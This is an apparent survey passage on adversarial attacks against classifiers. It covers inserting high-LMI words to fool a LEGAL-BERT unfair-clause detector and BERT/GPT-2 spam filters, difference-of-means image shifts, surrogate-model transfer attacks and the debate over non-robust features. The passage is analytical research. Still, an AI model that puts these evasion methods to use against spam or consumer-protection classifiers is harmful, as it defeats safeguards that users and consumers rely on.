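Naive Bayes and maximum entropy filters process words one by one. Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, process words in context, so single-word frequencies might matter less to them. Xu, Broda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Attack on Unfair ToS Clause Detection*, using a classifier that flags unfair clauses in websites' terms of service. A company's lawyers have a reason to evade such a classifier because it could warn consumers. The researchers fine-tuned LEGAL-BERT, a transformer for legal text, on contracts from a public set of 100, in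 which fair clauses outnumber unfair ones by nine to one.

They chose words by two measures of how strongly a word w goes with a label l. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how common the label is among texts that contain the word with how common it is overall:

PMI(w, l) = log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

The naive Bayes weight of a word is its PMI with spam minus its PMI with legitimate mail, so the two methods rest on the same counts. Local mutual information (LMI) multiplies PMI by the share of all texts that contain the word and carry the label:

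LMI(w, l) = p(w, l) × log [ p(l | w) / p(l) ]

LMI's extra factor matters a great deal for rare words. Suppose there are 10,000 clauses, 9,000 of them fair. One word appears in a single clause, which happens to be fair. Another appears in 2,000 clauses, of which 1,900 are fair. The rare word has a PMI of 0.105 with the fair label, the highest value any word can reach here, even though one clause is very little evidence. The common word has a PMI of only 0.054, but its LMI is nearly a thousand times higher than the rare word's. A neural network also has 1,900 chances to associate the common word with fairness, but only one chance for the rare word.

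Xu and colleagues inserted the eight words with the highest LMI for the fair label into unfair clauses, and the classifier's accuracy on these clauses fell from 80% to around 60%. The eight words with the highest PMI lowered it only to around 76%. Both lists have the same length and come from the same data, so the gap suggests that the classifier was affected by which words were inserted, not just by the presence of extra words.

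For comparison, they also built universal triggers, short strings of words that an attacker can insert into any input, from the model's own gradients. The method starts with placeholder words and uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would push the classifier hardest towards "fair". It then keeps the best combinations and repeats. An eight-token trigger built this way and placed in the middle of the sentence cut accuracy to 16.9%. Eight words chosen from the data alone reduced accuracy by about a third as much.

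The attacker in this experiment had the classifier's own training set, the strongest of the three kinds of data access, and Xu and colleagues present the result as a warning about leaked training data. A company with its own collection of contracts would probably do somewhat worse. The words must also go unnoticed by human readers. In a test with 19 people, asked to pick out the altered sentence from four, the LMI words were harder to spot than the unrestricted gradient triggers, which contained word fragments and special symbols, but easier to spot than gradient triggers limited to whole words. The participants came from the researchers' own circle. A consumer who never reads the terms wouldn't notice any of these triggers.

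### Newer tests on language models

Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, padded spam with extra words to get it past two fine-tuned transformers, BERT and GPT-2. Their method relies only partly on the data. They collected words that appeared only in legitimate mail, then narrowed the list by attacking a simpler surrogate classifier to see which words mattered. The fully trained models missed 0.9% to 3.3% of unpadded spam. They missed 33% to 52% when the words, or a sentence made from them, came after the message's first sentence, 2% to 10% when the padding came at the end, and 100% when it came at the very start.

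Much of this pattern may simply come from truncation, though Tang and Li attribute it to the way early text affects how a model processes what follows. They cut every message to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). The sentence they wrote for one collection has 27 words and seven punctuation marks, so when it comes first it fills the 32-token window and none of the spam reaches the model. Padding at the end of a longer message falls outside the window. The results for padding placed between the start and the end are better evidence that these models respond to words from legitimate mail, although even there the padding may push some of the spam out of the window. Other recent work on deep-learning filters, such as *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025), belongs with the practical side of spam filtering.

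Their word lists support Graham's old objection. The words from the emails of Enron, the failed energy company, include names peculiar to that company, and those from a linguists' mailing list are mostly linguistic terms. An attacker without mail from inside either group would be unlikely to find these words by counting. The models' poor performance outside their training data is consistent with this. After training on Enron mail, BERT reached 98.9% accuracy on Enron mail but only 30.8% on text messages, most of which it classified as spam.

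A drop in accuracy after inserting a word doesn't prove that the word's statistics caused it. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) includes tests with single hand-picked words. With one pair of labels, adding "spaghetti" cut a classifier's accuracy from 91.0% to 19.6%, but with another pair it raised accuracy from 79.5% to 89.7%. "Because" lowered accuracy by ten points in one setting and raised it by eight in another. An attacker who picks a word by intuition may therefore help the classifier, as spammers did with random dictionary words. Counting how often each word appears with each label should reduce that risk, but an experiment must compare this method with words chosen some other way to show that the counting helped.

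An attacker can also use patterns other than individual words. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding unwanted shortcuts in text classifiers, gives a language model batches of training examples without their labels and has it propose recurring patterns that shouldn't matter to the task. These can involve structure or relations between parts of a text as well as vocabulary. The language model writes each pattern as an expression that is true or false of any input, so a program can count how often it holds. The method is meant to help engineers audit their own classifiers, and it then tests the patterns by editing texts. But proposing and counting patterns requires only data, so an attacker with labelled examples could rank them as Lowd and Meek ranked words.

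### Shifting images along the class means

The difference-of-means attack on images takes the average image of the input's category and the average image of another category, and moves the input in the direction from the first average to the second. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, worked out when this should fool a classifier the attacker has never examined. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of pixel values, moving an image in some direction changes the score in proportion to how far the weights point that way. The weights of an accurate classifier of this kind usually point at least partly from one average towards the other, so a shift of about half the distance between the averages is typically enough to fool it. The shift of 0.4 that ruined the weak features in the numerical model of Tsipras and colleagues is an example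 of this attack, since it covers the whole distance between the means of 0.2 and −0.2.

They extended the argument to more complex classifiers, which transform the pixels into features and then take a weighted sum of them. The attack still works if the weights remain aligned with the difference in averages after the transformation, and if the transformation roughly preserves the direction of the shift. They tested this on handwritten 3s and 7s from MNIST, a standard collection of digits. The same shift, computed without any model, reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 98.2% to 39%, a simple neural network's from 99.3% to 43%, and that of a convolutional network, the type designed for images, from 99.9% to 76%. Only the convolutional network failed to meet their condition, because its transformation did not preserve the direction well enough. People could still read the altered digits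 easily, though some showed a faint trace of the other digit.

Tramèr and colleagues also tried the attack on Android malware. Changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 binary features lowered accuracy from over 94% to 65% for a linear detector and 72% for a neural network. They altered feature values rather than working programs, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could make these changes and still have a working program. They note that the average of all malware is unlikely to be a valid program.

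The attack fared much worse on photographs. Bhagoji, He and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks using Efficient Query Mechanisms*, used it as a baseline for their own query attacks. They moved every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction of the other category's average:

x′ = x + ε · sign(μ_t − μ_o)

Here μ_o is the average image of the original category, and μ_t is the average image of the category whose average is nearest to μ_o. On MNIST, with ε at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack fooled two convolutional networks 44.8% and 81.5% of the time, compared with about 8% for random noise of the same size. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, with ε at 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, it fooled two larger networks only 9.3% and 6.7% of the time, compared with error rates of 7.6% and 5.6% on unaltered photographs. Random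 noise fooled them 19.4% and 17.1% of the time.

So on CIFAR-10 the attack does not beat a random change, even though it uses knowledge of the data. The limit on the size of the change, about ten times smaller than on MNIST, can't be the whole reason, because it applied to the random noise too. Bhagoji and colleagues infer that the boundaries between categories in their MNIST networks are closer to perpendicular to the difference in averages than those in their CIFAR-10 networks. The images make this plausible. MNIST digits all have the same size and sit in the centre, so the average of many 3s still looks like a 3. A dog can appear anywhere in a photograph and face any way, so averaging thousands of dog photographs leaves a blur that reflects typical backgrounds more than dogs.

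Even on MNIST, the difference-of-means attack was weaker than the same paper's query attack, which estimates the gradient for each image from the target's reported probabilities. One step along this estimate fooled the two MNIST networks 92.9% and 98.9% of the time and the two CIFAR-10 networks 86.0% and 88.2%, and repeating the step brought all four to 100%. The difference of means gives the same direction for every image in a category, even if a particular image is close to some other boundary. The gap widened when the attacker had to reach a chosen category. The difference of means then succeeded 15.0% and 35.5% of the time on MNIST and about 1% on CIFAR-10, while repeated query steps still reached almost 100%.

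Ilyas and colleagues showed that photographs contain many proxy features, so the poor result on CIFAR-10 reflects a weakness of averages as a way to find them. An average describes each pixel separately and misses any signal that lies in a combination of pixels. Tramèr and colleagues built an extreme case by adding a mark to two central pixels of their digits. The two pixels had opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. If positive and negative values are equally common, each pixel averages zero in both categories, so the difference of means does not reveal the mark, even though the pair is enough to identify the digit perfectly. A classifier that could multiply pixels together learned the mark, and flipping one pixel's sign fooled it, while changes computed on a linear classifier did not. An attacker could look for such signals by counting pairs, but an MNIST image of 784 pixels has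 306,936 of them, and a signal may involve three pixels or many more. Training a model on the data is a more practical way to search for combinations.

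## Attacks built on a surrogate model

An attacker who trains a surrogate on similar data needs to know only which changes to a particular input push the surrogate towards a wrong answer, and does not have to identify a proxy feature.

### Following the surrogate's loss

The attacker gathers labelled examples similar to the target's training data, trains a surrogate model on them, alters an input until the surrogate misclassifies it, and submits the altered input to the target. Only the last step involves the target, and for a spammer or a card thief that step is usually the real attempt rather than a test.

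To alter the input, the attacker uses the loss, the number that training minimises. The loss is close to zero when a classifier gives the correct label a high probability, and it grows as that probability falls. Training holds the examples fixed and adjusts the parameters to lower the loss. The attacker instead holds the surrogate's parameters fixed and adjusts the input to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input tells them, for each feature, how fast the loss rises as that feature increases. The quickest form of the attack takes a single step:

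x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(y, x, ŵ))

Here ŵ is the surrogate's parameters, y is the true label, ℓ is the loss and ε is the most that any feature may change. The sign function keeps only the direction of each change, so every pixel moves up or down by exactly ε. The attacker then clips any value outside the permitted range, such as a pixel brighter than white.

The formula looks like the difference-of-means shift, with the gradient in place of the difference between two averages. But the gradient depends on x, so each image gets its own direction, which can reflect signals carried by combinations of pixels. In the digits that Tramèr and colleagues marked, only the product of two pixels, x₁x₂, identified the mark. If a surrogate's score includes x₁x₂, its slope with respect to x₁ includes x₂, which is not zero, so the attacker can see which way to push x₁ in that image.

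Taking more steps makes an attack stronger against the surrogate but not always against the target. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested many published attacks under the same settings, usually computing the changes on the image classifier ResNet-50 and testing them on 1,000 photographs. One step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the photographs and VGG-16, a different network, on 54.6%. Ten smaller steps fooled ResNet-50 on 99.6% but VGG-16 on only 36.5%, because the extra steps had adapted the changes to weaknesses specific to ResNet-50.

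Several methods aim to keep the changes from being specific to the surrogate. Momentum, which carries part of the earlier steps' direction into each new step, raised success on VGG-16 to 57.9%. Another method is to attack several surrogates at once, so that a change has to work on all of them. With momentum, changes computed on ResNet-50 alone fooled ViT, a transformer for images, on 14.5% of the photographs, and changes computed on four networks together fooled it on 32.2%. Demontis and colleagues say the attacker should use the whole permitted change instead of stopping as soon as the surrogate errs, because an input that the surrogate misclassifies with high confidence is more likely to fool the target too.

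### Less and less data

Szegedy and colleagues had already shown that a network trained on an independent sample from the target's training distribution could serve as a surrogate, even with a different architecture. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, objected that many classifiers learn from tens of thousands of labelled examples, which an outsider may be unable to collect. Their attacker collects a few inputs and has the target label them.

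The researchers tested a surrogate attack on MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on 50,000 MNIST digits they had uploaded and then returned only the network's labels. They had MetaMind label 150 other MNIST digits and trained a surrogate on the results. They then moved each image slightly in the direction in which the surrogate's output changed fastest, sent the new images for labelling, and trained the surrogate again. Moving the images this way concentrated the queries where more labels were most needed to match the surrogate to the target, and each round doubled the collection. After six rounds, digits altered by one gradient step with ε at 0.3 fooled MetaMind's network 84.24% of the time, compared with an error rate of about 5% on ordinary digits.

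In another version, the attacker had no MNIST images. Papernot and colleagues wrote ten copies of each digit on a laptop trackpad, and these 100 images grew to 6,400 over the same six rounds. The surrogate classified only 67.00% of MNIST's test digits correctly, but the target misclassified 78.72% of the digits altered using it. A surrogate can evidently be useful despite poor accuracy, as long as its gradients resemble the target's. With simpler surrogates, the method also caused classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google to misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of altered digits, respectively.

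This attacker needed to know what kind of input the target takes, what labels it gives, and what a few typical inputs look like. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead of typical inputs, their surrogates failed to learn, probably because noise does not resemble digits. Knowing the architecture also helped. In tests against a target of their own, the surrogate with the same architecture produced changes that fooled the target 75.74% of the time, compared with 43.48% to 65.95% for eight other architectures. They call the effect of architecture limited, but that seems too weak a description for a range that wide.

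Digits are also an easy test. The difference-of-means shift, which uses no model, did almost as well at the same ε against one of the networks that Bhagoji and colleagues attacked. Papernot and colleagues showed that a surrogate trained on a few images and many queries works, but their MNIST results can't show how much it adds to plain averages.

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (Li, Guo and Chen, 2020) does without queries as well. It assumes an attacker who has only some tens of images from the target's problem domain and no access to the target's training set. An ordinary classifier trained on so few images would memorise them, so Li, Guo and Chen trained small models to reconstruct images instead. They found that the best version had to produce, from each image, a typical example of its category. This attacker is close to the data-only attacker, since both need to know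 the task and have examples of it, but this one uses a model to search for adversarial images.

### Three predictors of transfer

Demontis and colleagues wanted to predict when an attack computed on one model will work on another. They define the transferability of an altered input as the target's loss on it. If δ̂ is the change that the attacker computed on the surrogate, and w stands for the target's parameters, then for small changes

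ℓ(y, x + δ̂, w) ≈ ℓ(y, x, w) + δ̂ᵀ ∇ₓ ℓ(y, x, w)

The last term is what the attack gains. Suppose the limit ε applies to the total length of the change, measured as ordinary straight-line distance. The best change against the surrogate then runs along the surrogate's gradient for a length of ε. Writing ĝ for the surrogate's gradient and g for the target's, the gain is

Δℓ = ε · (ĝᵀg) / ‖ĝ‖ ≤ ε · ‖g‖

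The right-hand side is the gain of a white-box attacker, who can follow g itself. Two of the three predictors come straight out of this expression:

- **Size of the input gradients:** S = ‖g‖, which depends only on the target and measures how steeply its loss can rise.
- **Gradient alignment:** R = (ĝᵀg) / (‖ĝ‖ ‖g‖), the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

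The gain from a transfer attack is therefore ε · S · R. In an example with two input features, the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the target's is (4, 3), so both have length 5. With ε at 1, the attacker changes the input by (0.6, 0.8), and the target's loss rises by 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8. A white-box attacker would have gained 5, so R is 0.96. If the target's gradient were (4, −3), its length would still be 5, but the same change would gain 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0.

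The remaining predictor concerns luck in training. If the attacker had drawn a different sample from the same distribution, the surrogate would have come out somewhat differently, and so would its loss on a given input. The variability of the loss is its variance over such samples:

V = E[ℓ(y, x, ŵ)²] − (E[ℓ(y, x, ŵ)])²

where E is the average over training sets for the surrogate. If four samples gave losses of 2, 2, 2 and 2, V would be 0. If they gave 0, 4, 0 and 4, the mean would still be 2 but V would be 4. In the second case, an input that looks promising on one surrogate may be useless on the next, and the target is in effect one more draw.

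They tested these ideas on images of the digits 8 and 9. They trained the target on 5,900 images and the surrogate on a different 5,900, without querying the target. They used six kinds of learning algorithm, including neural networks, and trained a simple and a complex version of each. The simple versions were kept from fitting every training example closely, for instance by a penalty on large weights.

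In each of the five algorithms that could be attacked directly, the complex version had larger input gradients and was easier to fool in a white-box attack. Gradient size is a useful comparison only within one algorithm, since a complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients of all but was not the easiest to fool. Gradient alignment allows comparisons across algorithms. The better two models' gradients aligned, the more similar the changes computed on them were, and the closer a transfer attack came to a white-box one.

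Attacks built on simple surrogates, whose loss varied less, also transferred better on average. This held when the surrogates learned from only 20% of their data, or 1,180 images, and the errors they caused were similar. Demontis and colleagues conclude that an attacker can fool most classifiers in this setting with no queries and a small amount of similar data. This supports the second premise more strongly than Papernot and colleagues' result does, because the attack used nothing from the target. However, the task had only two categories, and the sample came from exactly the same source as the target's training data.

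The attacker cannot calculate S or R, because both need the target's gradient. They can estimate V by training surrogates on different parts of their own data and checking whether the surrogates agree. Demontis and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose a simple surrogate. The drawback is that the attack is easier to see, since the digits that fooled simple models needed larger changes than those that fooled complex ones. They likewise advise defenders to prefer the simplest model that performs well enough.

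The formula is also limited because it treats the loss as linear, which is less accurate for larger changes. Under this approximation, an attack that uses a surrogate's gradient can never do better than one that uses the target's own. Demontis and colleagues note that earlier work had sometimes found the opposite, apparently because a smoother surrogate helped the attack avoid local optima in the target's loss.

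Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, have no gradient for an attacker to follow, but changes computed on other models still fooled them on the digits. One tree labelled an image an 8 if a certain pixel was above 0.002, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Such an attack changes almost every pixel slightly, so it is likely to cross some threshold in every tree.

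In their tests on Android malware, Demontis and colleagues let the attacker add at most 30 of 5,000 features to each malicious app and remove none, so as not to break the program. Their main findings held, but the random forests were much harder to fool this time, because a handful of changes seldom affects all the trees. The vulnerability of the same kind of model therefore depended on what the attacker was allowed to change.

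### What a success rate counts

Wang and colleagues define an attack's success rate as the share of altered images that the target misclassifies, which includes images it would have misclassified without the attack. One of their targets was a network with adversarial training, meaning it was trained on inputs altered to mislead it. Against this network, the success rate was 40.0% for the one-step attack, 39.7% for the ten-step attack and 40.6% for the attack with momentum. Since the attacks' success rates differ a good deal against other networks, most of the 40% is probably errors the network would have made anyway. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) avoids this problem by testing only on images that every system under comparison classifies correctly before the attack.

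Averages can also mislead when they include the surrogate. Wang and colleagues' averages cover 13 models, including their surrogate, ResNet-50. For the ten-step attack, the average is 27.7%, but it falls to about 21.7% without ResNet-50.

The size of the change matters even more. The usual limit in this literature, which Wang and colleagues also use, is 16/255, so each colour value may change by up to 16 on a scale from 0 to 255. *Shared Vulnerabilities* recommends 4/255 for its main test, because larger changes may succeed by visibly damaging the picture, and its original label may then no longer be correct.

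It also recommends testing whether attacks transfer between an ordinary model and a hardened one with the same architecture. If an attack transfers easily between two hardened models but not between a hardened model and an ordinary one, the likely reason is the shared hardening rather than the architecture.

Wang and colleagues mention that many studies test altered images held in memory at full numerical precision, whereas a real attacker has to save the image to a file, which rounds every pixel value. They also mention that newer published versions of standard networks are harder to fool than older ones with the same name, so a success rate is hard to interpret unless the version is reported.

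The attacker's goal has the largest effect. An untargeted attack succeeds if the target gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the target gives the answer the attacker chose. The table shows how two attacks from Wang and colleagues' benchmark performed against four transformers. One uses a plain ensemble of surrogates. The other, MBA, averages over many plausible versions of a surrogate, which should make it less dependent on random variation in one training run.

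| Attack | Goal | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | any wrong category | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| Plain ensemble | a chosen category | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| MBA | any wrong category | 53.7% | 60.7% | 87.3% | 82.1% |
| MBA | a chosen category | 14.8% | 27.1% | 68.5% | 52.3% |

The plain ensemble was useless for targeted attacks, in which the attacker wants a particular answer, even though Wang and colleagues allowed these attacks 300 steps instead of ten. MBA kept much of its effectiveness. *Shared Vulnerabilities* reports that most targeted attacks at 4/255 succeed almost 0% of the time.

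It is still unclear which methods work best for targeted attacks. Wang and colleagues conclude that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better, and they single out Everywhere among the attacks that transform the image. But in their own results, Everywhere had an average success rate of 41.3%, while L2T, a method designed for untargeted attacks, averaged 56.6%.

Targeted and untargeted attacks on a spam filter are the same, because the only wrong answer for a spam message is "legitimate". Success rates from classifiers with 1,000 categories don't carry over directly, since an untargeted attack on such a classifier can succeed by getting a photograph of one dog breed classified as any similar breed.

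### What knowledge of the distribution is worth

The networks in Wang and colleagues' benchmark are standard ImageNet classifiers, so the surrogate and targets learned the same categories from the same dataset. Jalwana and colleagues regard sharing the target's dataset and its list of categories as hidden help. They varied the source of the surrogates' training images, the number of surrogates and the number of categories. The last four rows of this table all use the same three network designs.

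| Surrogates | Categories learned | Images | Average fall in the targets' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 2 | from the web | 20.51% |
| Two networks | 2 | from the web | 22.98% |
| Three networks | 2 | from the web | 33.63% |
| Three networks | 14 | from the web | 40.33% |
| Three networks | 24 | from the web | 53.89% |
| Three networks | 1,000 | ImageNet itself | 57.80% |

Using more surrogates and more categories together raised the damage by about 33 points. Replacing the web images and short category list with the target's own added less than 4 points, but it added 10 and 14 points for the two ensembles of four networks. More categories didn't always increase the damage. One of the four-network ensembles did slightly more damage after learning 14 categories (61.02%) than after learning 24 (58.11%).

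Jalwana and colleagues call their setting free of prior knowledge, but their attacker knew in general terms what the target had learned to recognise. Their program collected web images by searching for ImageNet's category names, and they then removed about a quarter of the images by hand because the labels were wrong. However, about 10 of the 25 categories they selected are not in the target's list, so the two sets of categories didn't have to match exactly.

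They also ran the attack in the other direction, using changes computed on ImageNet networks against their own small classifiers. Models with two categories lost 31.05% of their accuracy on average, models with 14 lost 37.97%, and models with 25 lost 49.91%. They suggest that two-category classifiers, such as spam filters, are inherently more robust. Part of the difference may be because a two-category model reduced to guessing is still right about half the time, while a 25-category model that guesses is right 4% of the time.

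An attack is harder when the attacker's data is unrelated to the classifier's task. In *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) used photographs of celebrities' faces to attack a network that classifies bird species. Their method starts from the observation that effective changes to an image tend to lie in relatively few directions. They show that, when the change is small, the shortest one that fools a classifier is a combination of the slopes of its category scores. At any one image, a classifier with 200 categories therefore allows at most 200 independent directions for such changes, out of the many thousands that the pixels provide.

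That proof concerns one image and one model at a time. Liu and colleagues tested experimentally whether different images and models share these directions. They computed the gradients of a ready-made reference network on the attacker's images and trained another network to compress these gradients into a small space. A query attack on the bird classifier then drew its trial directions from that space instead of from all possible directions.

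Without this guidance, the query attack needed a change with a median length of 1.81 to fool the bird classifier. The median fell to 0.58 when the guiding images were ImageNet's general mixture, 0.75 when they were faces, and 0.79 when they were cars. With changes of up to length 2, the classifier still got 45% of the test images right against the unguided attack, about 19% against the attack guided by faces, and 10% against the one guided by ImageNet. Raising the share of bird categories in the guiding images from 0% to 30% made the attack stronger, but with no birds it still clearly beat the unguided version.

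These results come from 100 test images, so small differences between guides mean little. More importantly, the attacker queried the target throughout. The faces made the queries more productive, but the experiment doesn't show that they would have been enough without queries. The reference network may also have given the attacker with only faces some information about birds, since ready-made image networks are usually trained on ImageNet, which includes goldfinches, juncos and magpies.

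The same reservation applies to perturbations that need no data. *Fast Feature Fool* (Mopuri, Garg and Babu, 2017) computed a single pattern that makes the layers of a downloaded network respond as strongly as possible, without showing the network any images. The pattern also fooled other networks when added to ordinary photographs. Although the attacker had no data, the downloaded network had been trained on more than a million photographs, and its parameters contain much of what an attacker could have learned from them.

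One attack in Wang and colleagues' benchmark uses the data distribution more deliberately, by retraining ResNet-50 so that its gradients follow the directions in which images become more or less typical of their category. Changes computed on this surrogate fooled ViT 75.3% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the momentum attack on the ordinary ResNet-50. They fooled the adversarially trained network 70.8% of the time, compared with 40.6%. Making an image less typical of its category seems to be a good way to fool models in general, whatever the reasons they share weaknesses. At 16/255, however, such a change may also come closer to altering what the picture shows.

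Knowing the training distribution is not sufficient for every purpose. With the same data and categories as the target, a standard ten-step attack still fooled ViT on only 7.5% of images, and the plain ensemble almost never produced the answer the attacker chose. This knowledge is not strictly necessary either, since queries or a network trained on related data can replace part of it. In Jalwana and colleagues' experiments, having the target's own data and category list instead of a rough substitute made a difference of 4 to 14 points of accuracy, so exact knowledge was helpful but not decisive. An attacker who cannot query the target and has no relevant model to download still needs data from near the target's distribution, though Demontis and colleagues' experiments on digits suggest that they may not need much.

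## Why the data leads different models to the same proxies

Transfer attacks succeed because separately trained classifiers often make the same mistakes. If these shared mistakes come from the data, anyone with similar data can expect someone else's model to rely on the proxies they find, as the third premise requires. But if the mistakes are accidents of particular training runs, success against one model is little evidence that the attack will work on another.

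*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) describes two possible worlds. In one, adversarial examples are bugs, meaning that the classifier relies on something that predicts nothing in ordinary images. Better training would remove the problem. In the other, adversarial examples are features, because the attacker reverses signals that help the classifier on ordinary images.

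### Training rewards whatever predicts

Ilyas and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples work by changing features that predict the label. Training lowers the loss by using any signal that correlates with the label, whether or not a small change to the input can reverse it. A faint pattern of pixels is therefore as useful as a tail or a pair of ears if it predicts equally well. How well a signal predicts depends on the training distribution, so two models trained on separate samples from the same distribution are likely to rely on similar signals. A change that reverses those signals for one model will often do so for the other.

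Suppose an input's label y is +1 or −1, and the input has two features that are normally distributed and independent within each category. The first feature has mean y and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05. The best classifier weights each feature by its mean for y = +1 divided by its variance. The weights are 1 and 40, and the classifier is right 98.7% of the time. Moving the second feature by 0.2 against the label takes a typical +1 input's score from 5 to −3 and cuts accuracy to about 9%. Moving the first feature by the same amount would lower the score only to 4.8.

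The second feature is fragile because it varies so little in the data that a move of 0.2 is four standard deviations. The attacker's limit ignores this and treats both features alike. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, for a model of this kind, vulnerability comes from this mismatch between the data's measure of distance and the attacker's. The mismatch is easy to estimate from a sample. Two engineers who each collect 1,000 examples will usually estimate the weight of 40 to within about 10%, and so will an attacker with a sample of the same size.

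This example has a single best classifier, but real data may contain several sets of signals that predict about equally well. Engstrom and colleagues concede that not every model will necessarily learn a useful non-robust feature in the data, since some architectures may be unable to. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether models learn the same features.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

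The main experiment by Ilyas and colleagues tests whether the changes that fool a classifier contain information about ordinary images:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the CIFAR-10 training photographs.
2. Choose a target category for each photograph.
3. Alter the photograph slightly until the classifier assigns it to the target category.
4. Save the altered photograph with the target category as its label.
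5. Train a new classifier on the saved photographs alone, and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

The change to each image was limited to a total length of 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, a change of that length alters each value by about 2 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A person looking at the saved set would see ordinary photographs with wrong labels, such as a dog labelled "ship".

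When the researchers chose the targets at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the normal test photographs right, compared with 95.3% for a classifier trained on the original photographs and 10% for guessing. The new classifier must have learned mostly from the small changes, because nothing a person could see in the training photographs pointed to the labels. Learning those changes would not have helped with ordinary photographs if they had reflected only quirks of the first classifier.

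In a harder version, the researchers chose targets by a fixed rule, such as always turning birds into "cats" and cats into "deer". Every photograph labelled "cat" therefore showed a bird. A classifier that learned the visible shapes would call real birds cats and get nearly everything wrong on the normal test. The new classifier got 43.7% right, so it had learned the hidden signals, even though the visible ones predicted the training labels just as well.

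Several groups have repeated the experiment. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, used the fixed rule with two ways of limiting the change. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, ran both versions, as did *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* in January 2026. The table gives accuracy on the normal test photographs. Restricted ImageNet has nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and insects, so random guessing would be about 11% accurate.

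| Experiment | Images | Random targets | Fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 43.7% |
| *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* | CIFAR-10 | 62.0% | 33.4% |
| Springer and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 46.8% | 21.9% |
| Nakkiran, limit on total length | CIFAR-10 | not run | 33.2% |
| Nakkiran, limit on each pixel | CIFAR-10 | not run | 23.7% |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet | 87.9% | 64.4% |
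| Springer and colleagues | Restricted ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels | 49.2% | 38.3% |

All the results are well above guessing, but they vary considerably with the network and the size of the change. With the limit on each pixel, Nakkiran's new classifier gave the answer that the visible shapes suggested on 40.4% of the test photographs and the correct answer on 23.7%. Engstrom and colleagues report that their classifiers relied more on the hidden signals than the visible ones, so which signals a classifier relies on more seems to depend on the set-up. Every experiment supports the weaker claim that classifiers can learn the hidden signals.

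The result also holds for medical images. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, from April 2026, repeated the random-target version on five sets of them. The new classifiers reached 59.24% on tissue slides, where guessing gets 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gets 50%. Training that discouraged non-robust features lowered accuracy on unaltered tissue slides from 88.55% to 76.08%, so a hospital that wants the most accurate classifier for its usual images has a reason to let it use those features.

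The same signals became less reliable when image quality changed. On slides with added noise, blur or compression, the ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 24.89%, compared with 45.78% for the one trained to avoid non-robust features. An attacker who collects data under different conditions may fail to find a proxy that stops being predictive when the images change. The experiments used only small networks and images of 32 × 32 pixels.

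### Leakage, copying and dimples

The random-target version has a flaw, measured in *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019): the attack can leak robust features into the labels. Suppose one robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. With random labels, half of the photographs labelled "cat" show cats and half show dogs, so the feature averages zero under that label. The attack then pushes all of them towards "cat", which raises the average to 0.1, and lowers the average for photographs labelled "dog" to −0.1. A classifier can learn from this small difference that a positive value means "cat", and will then use the robust feature to classify every ordinary photograph correctly.

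Goh trained a linear model on the random-target data, using only ten features that were provably robust to small changes, and it reached 23.5% accuracy on the normal CIFAR-10 test. The total accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3% (the 88% that Goh cites is for Restricted ImageNet), so leakage could account for more than a third of the result. It could account for more, because a linear model detects only the simplest leaks. The medical study also chose its targets at random, so leakage could explain part of its result too.

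With the fixed rule, leakage lowers the classifier's accuracy. In the cat and dog example, every photograph labelled "cat" shows a dog, and the attack moves the feature only from −1 to −0.9. A classifier that uses the feature learns that negative values mean "cat" and gets every ordinary photograph wrong. Goh's linear model scored 6.81% on this version, below guessing. The fixed rule's results are therefore better evidence for hidden signals, even though the accuracies are lower.

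Another objection is that the new classifier merely copies the first one. Eric Wallace raised it in the published discussion of the paper, and showed that networks can also learn useful things from ordinary mislabelled data. Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new classifier can't be copying parameters, because the experiment also works when the two classifiers have different architectures. They argue that it must be learning features from the first classifier, and that it could not do well on ordinary photographs if those features were useless there. The reply seems right, but a classifier that learns certain signals when no others are available might still not use them in ordinary data, which contains many other signals. Showing that models share proxies therefore requires a test on classifiers trained in the ordinary way.

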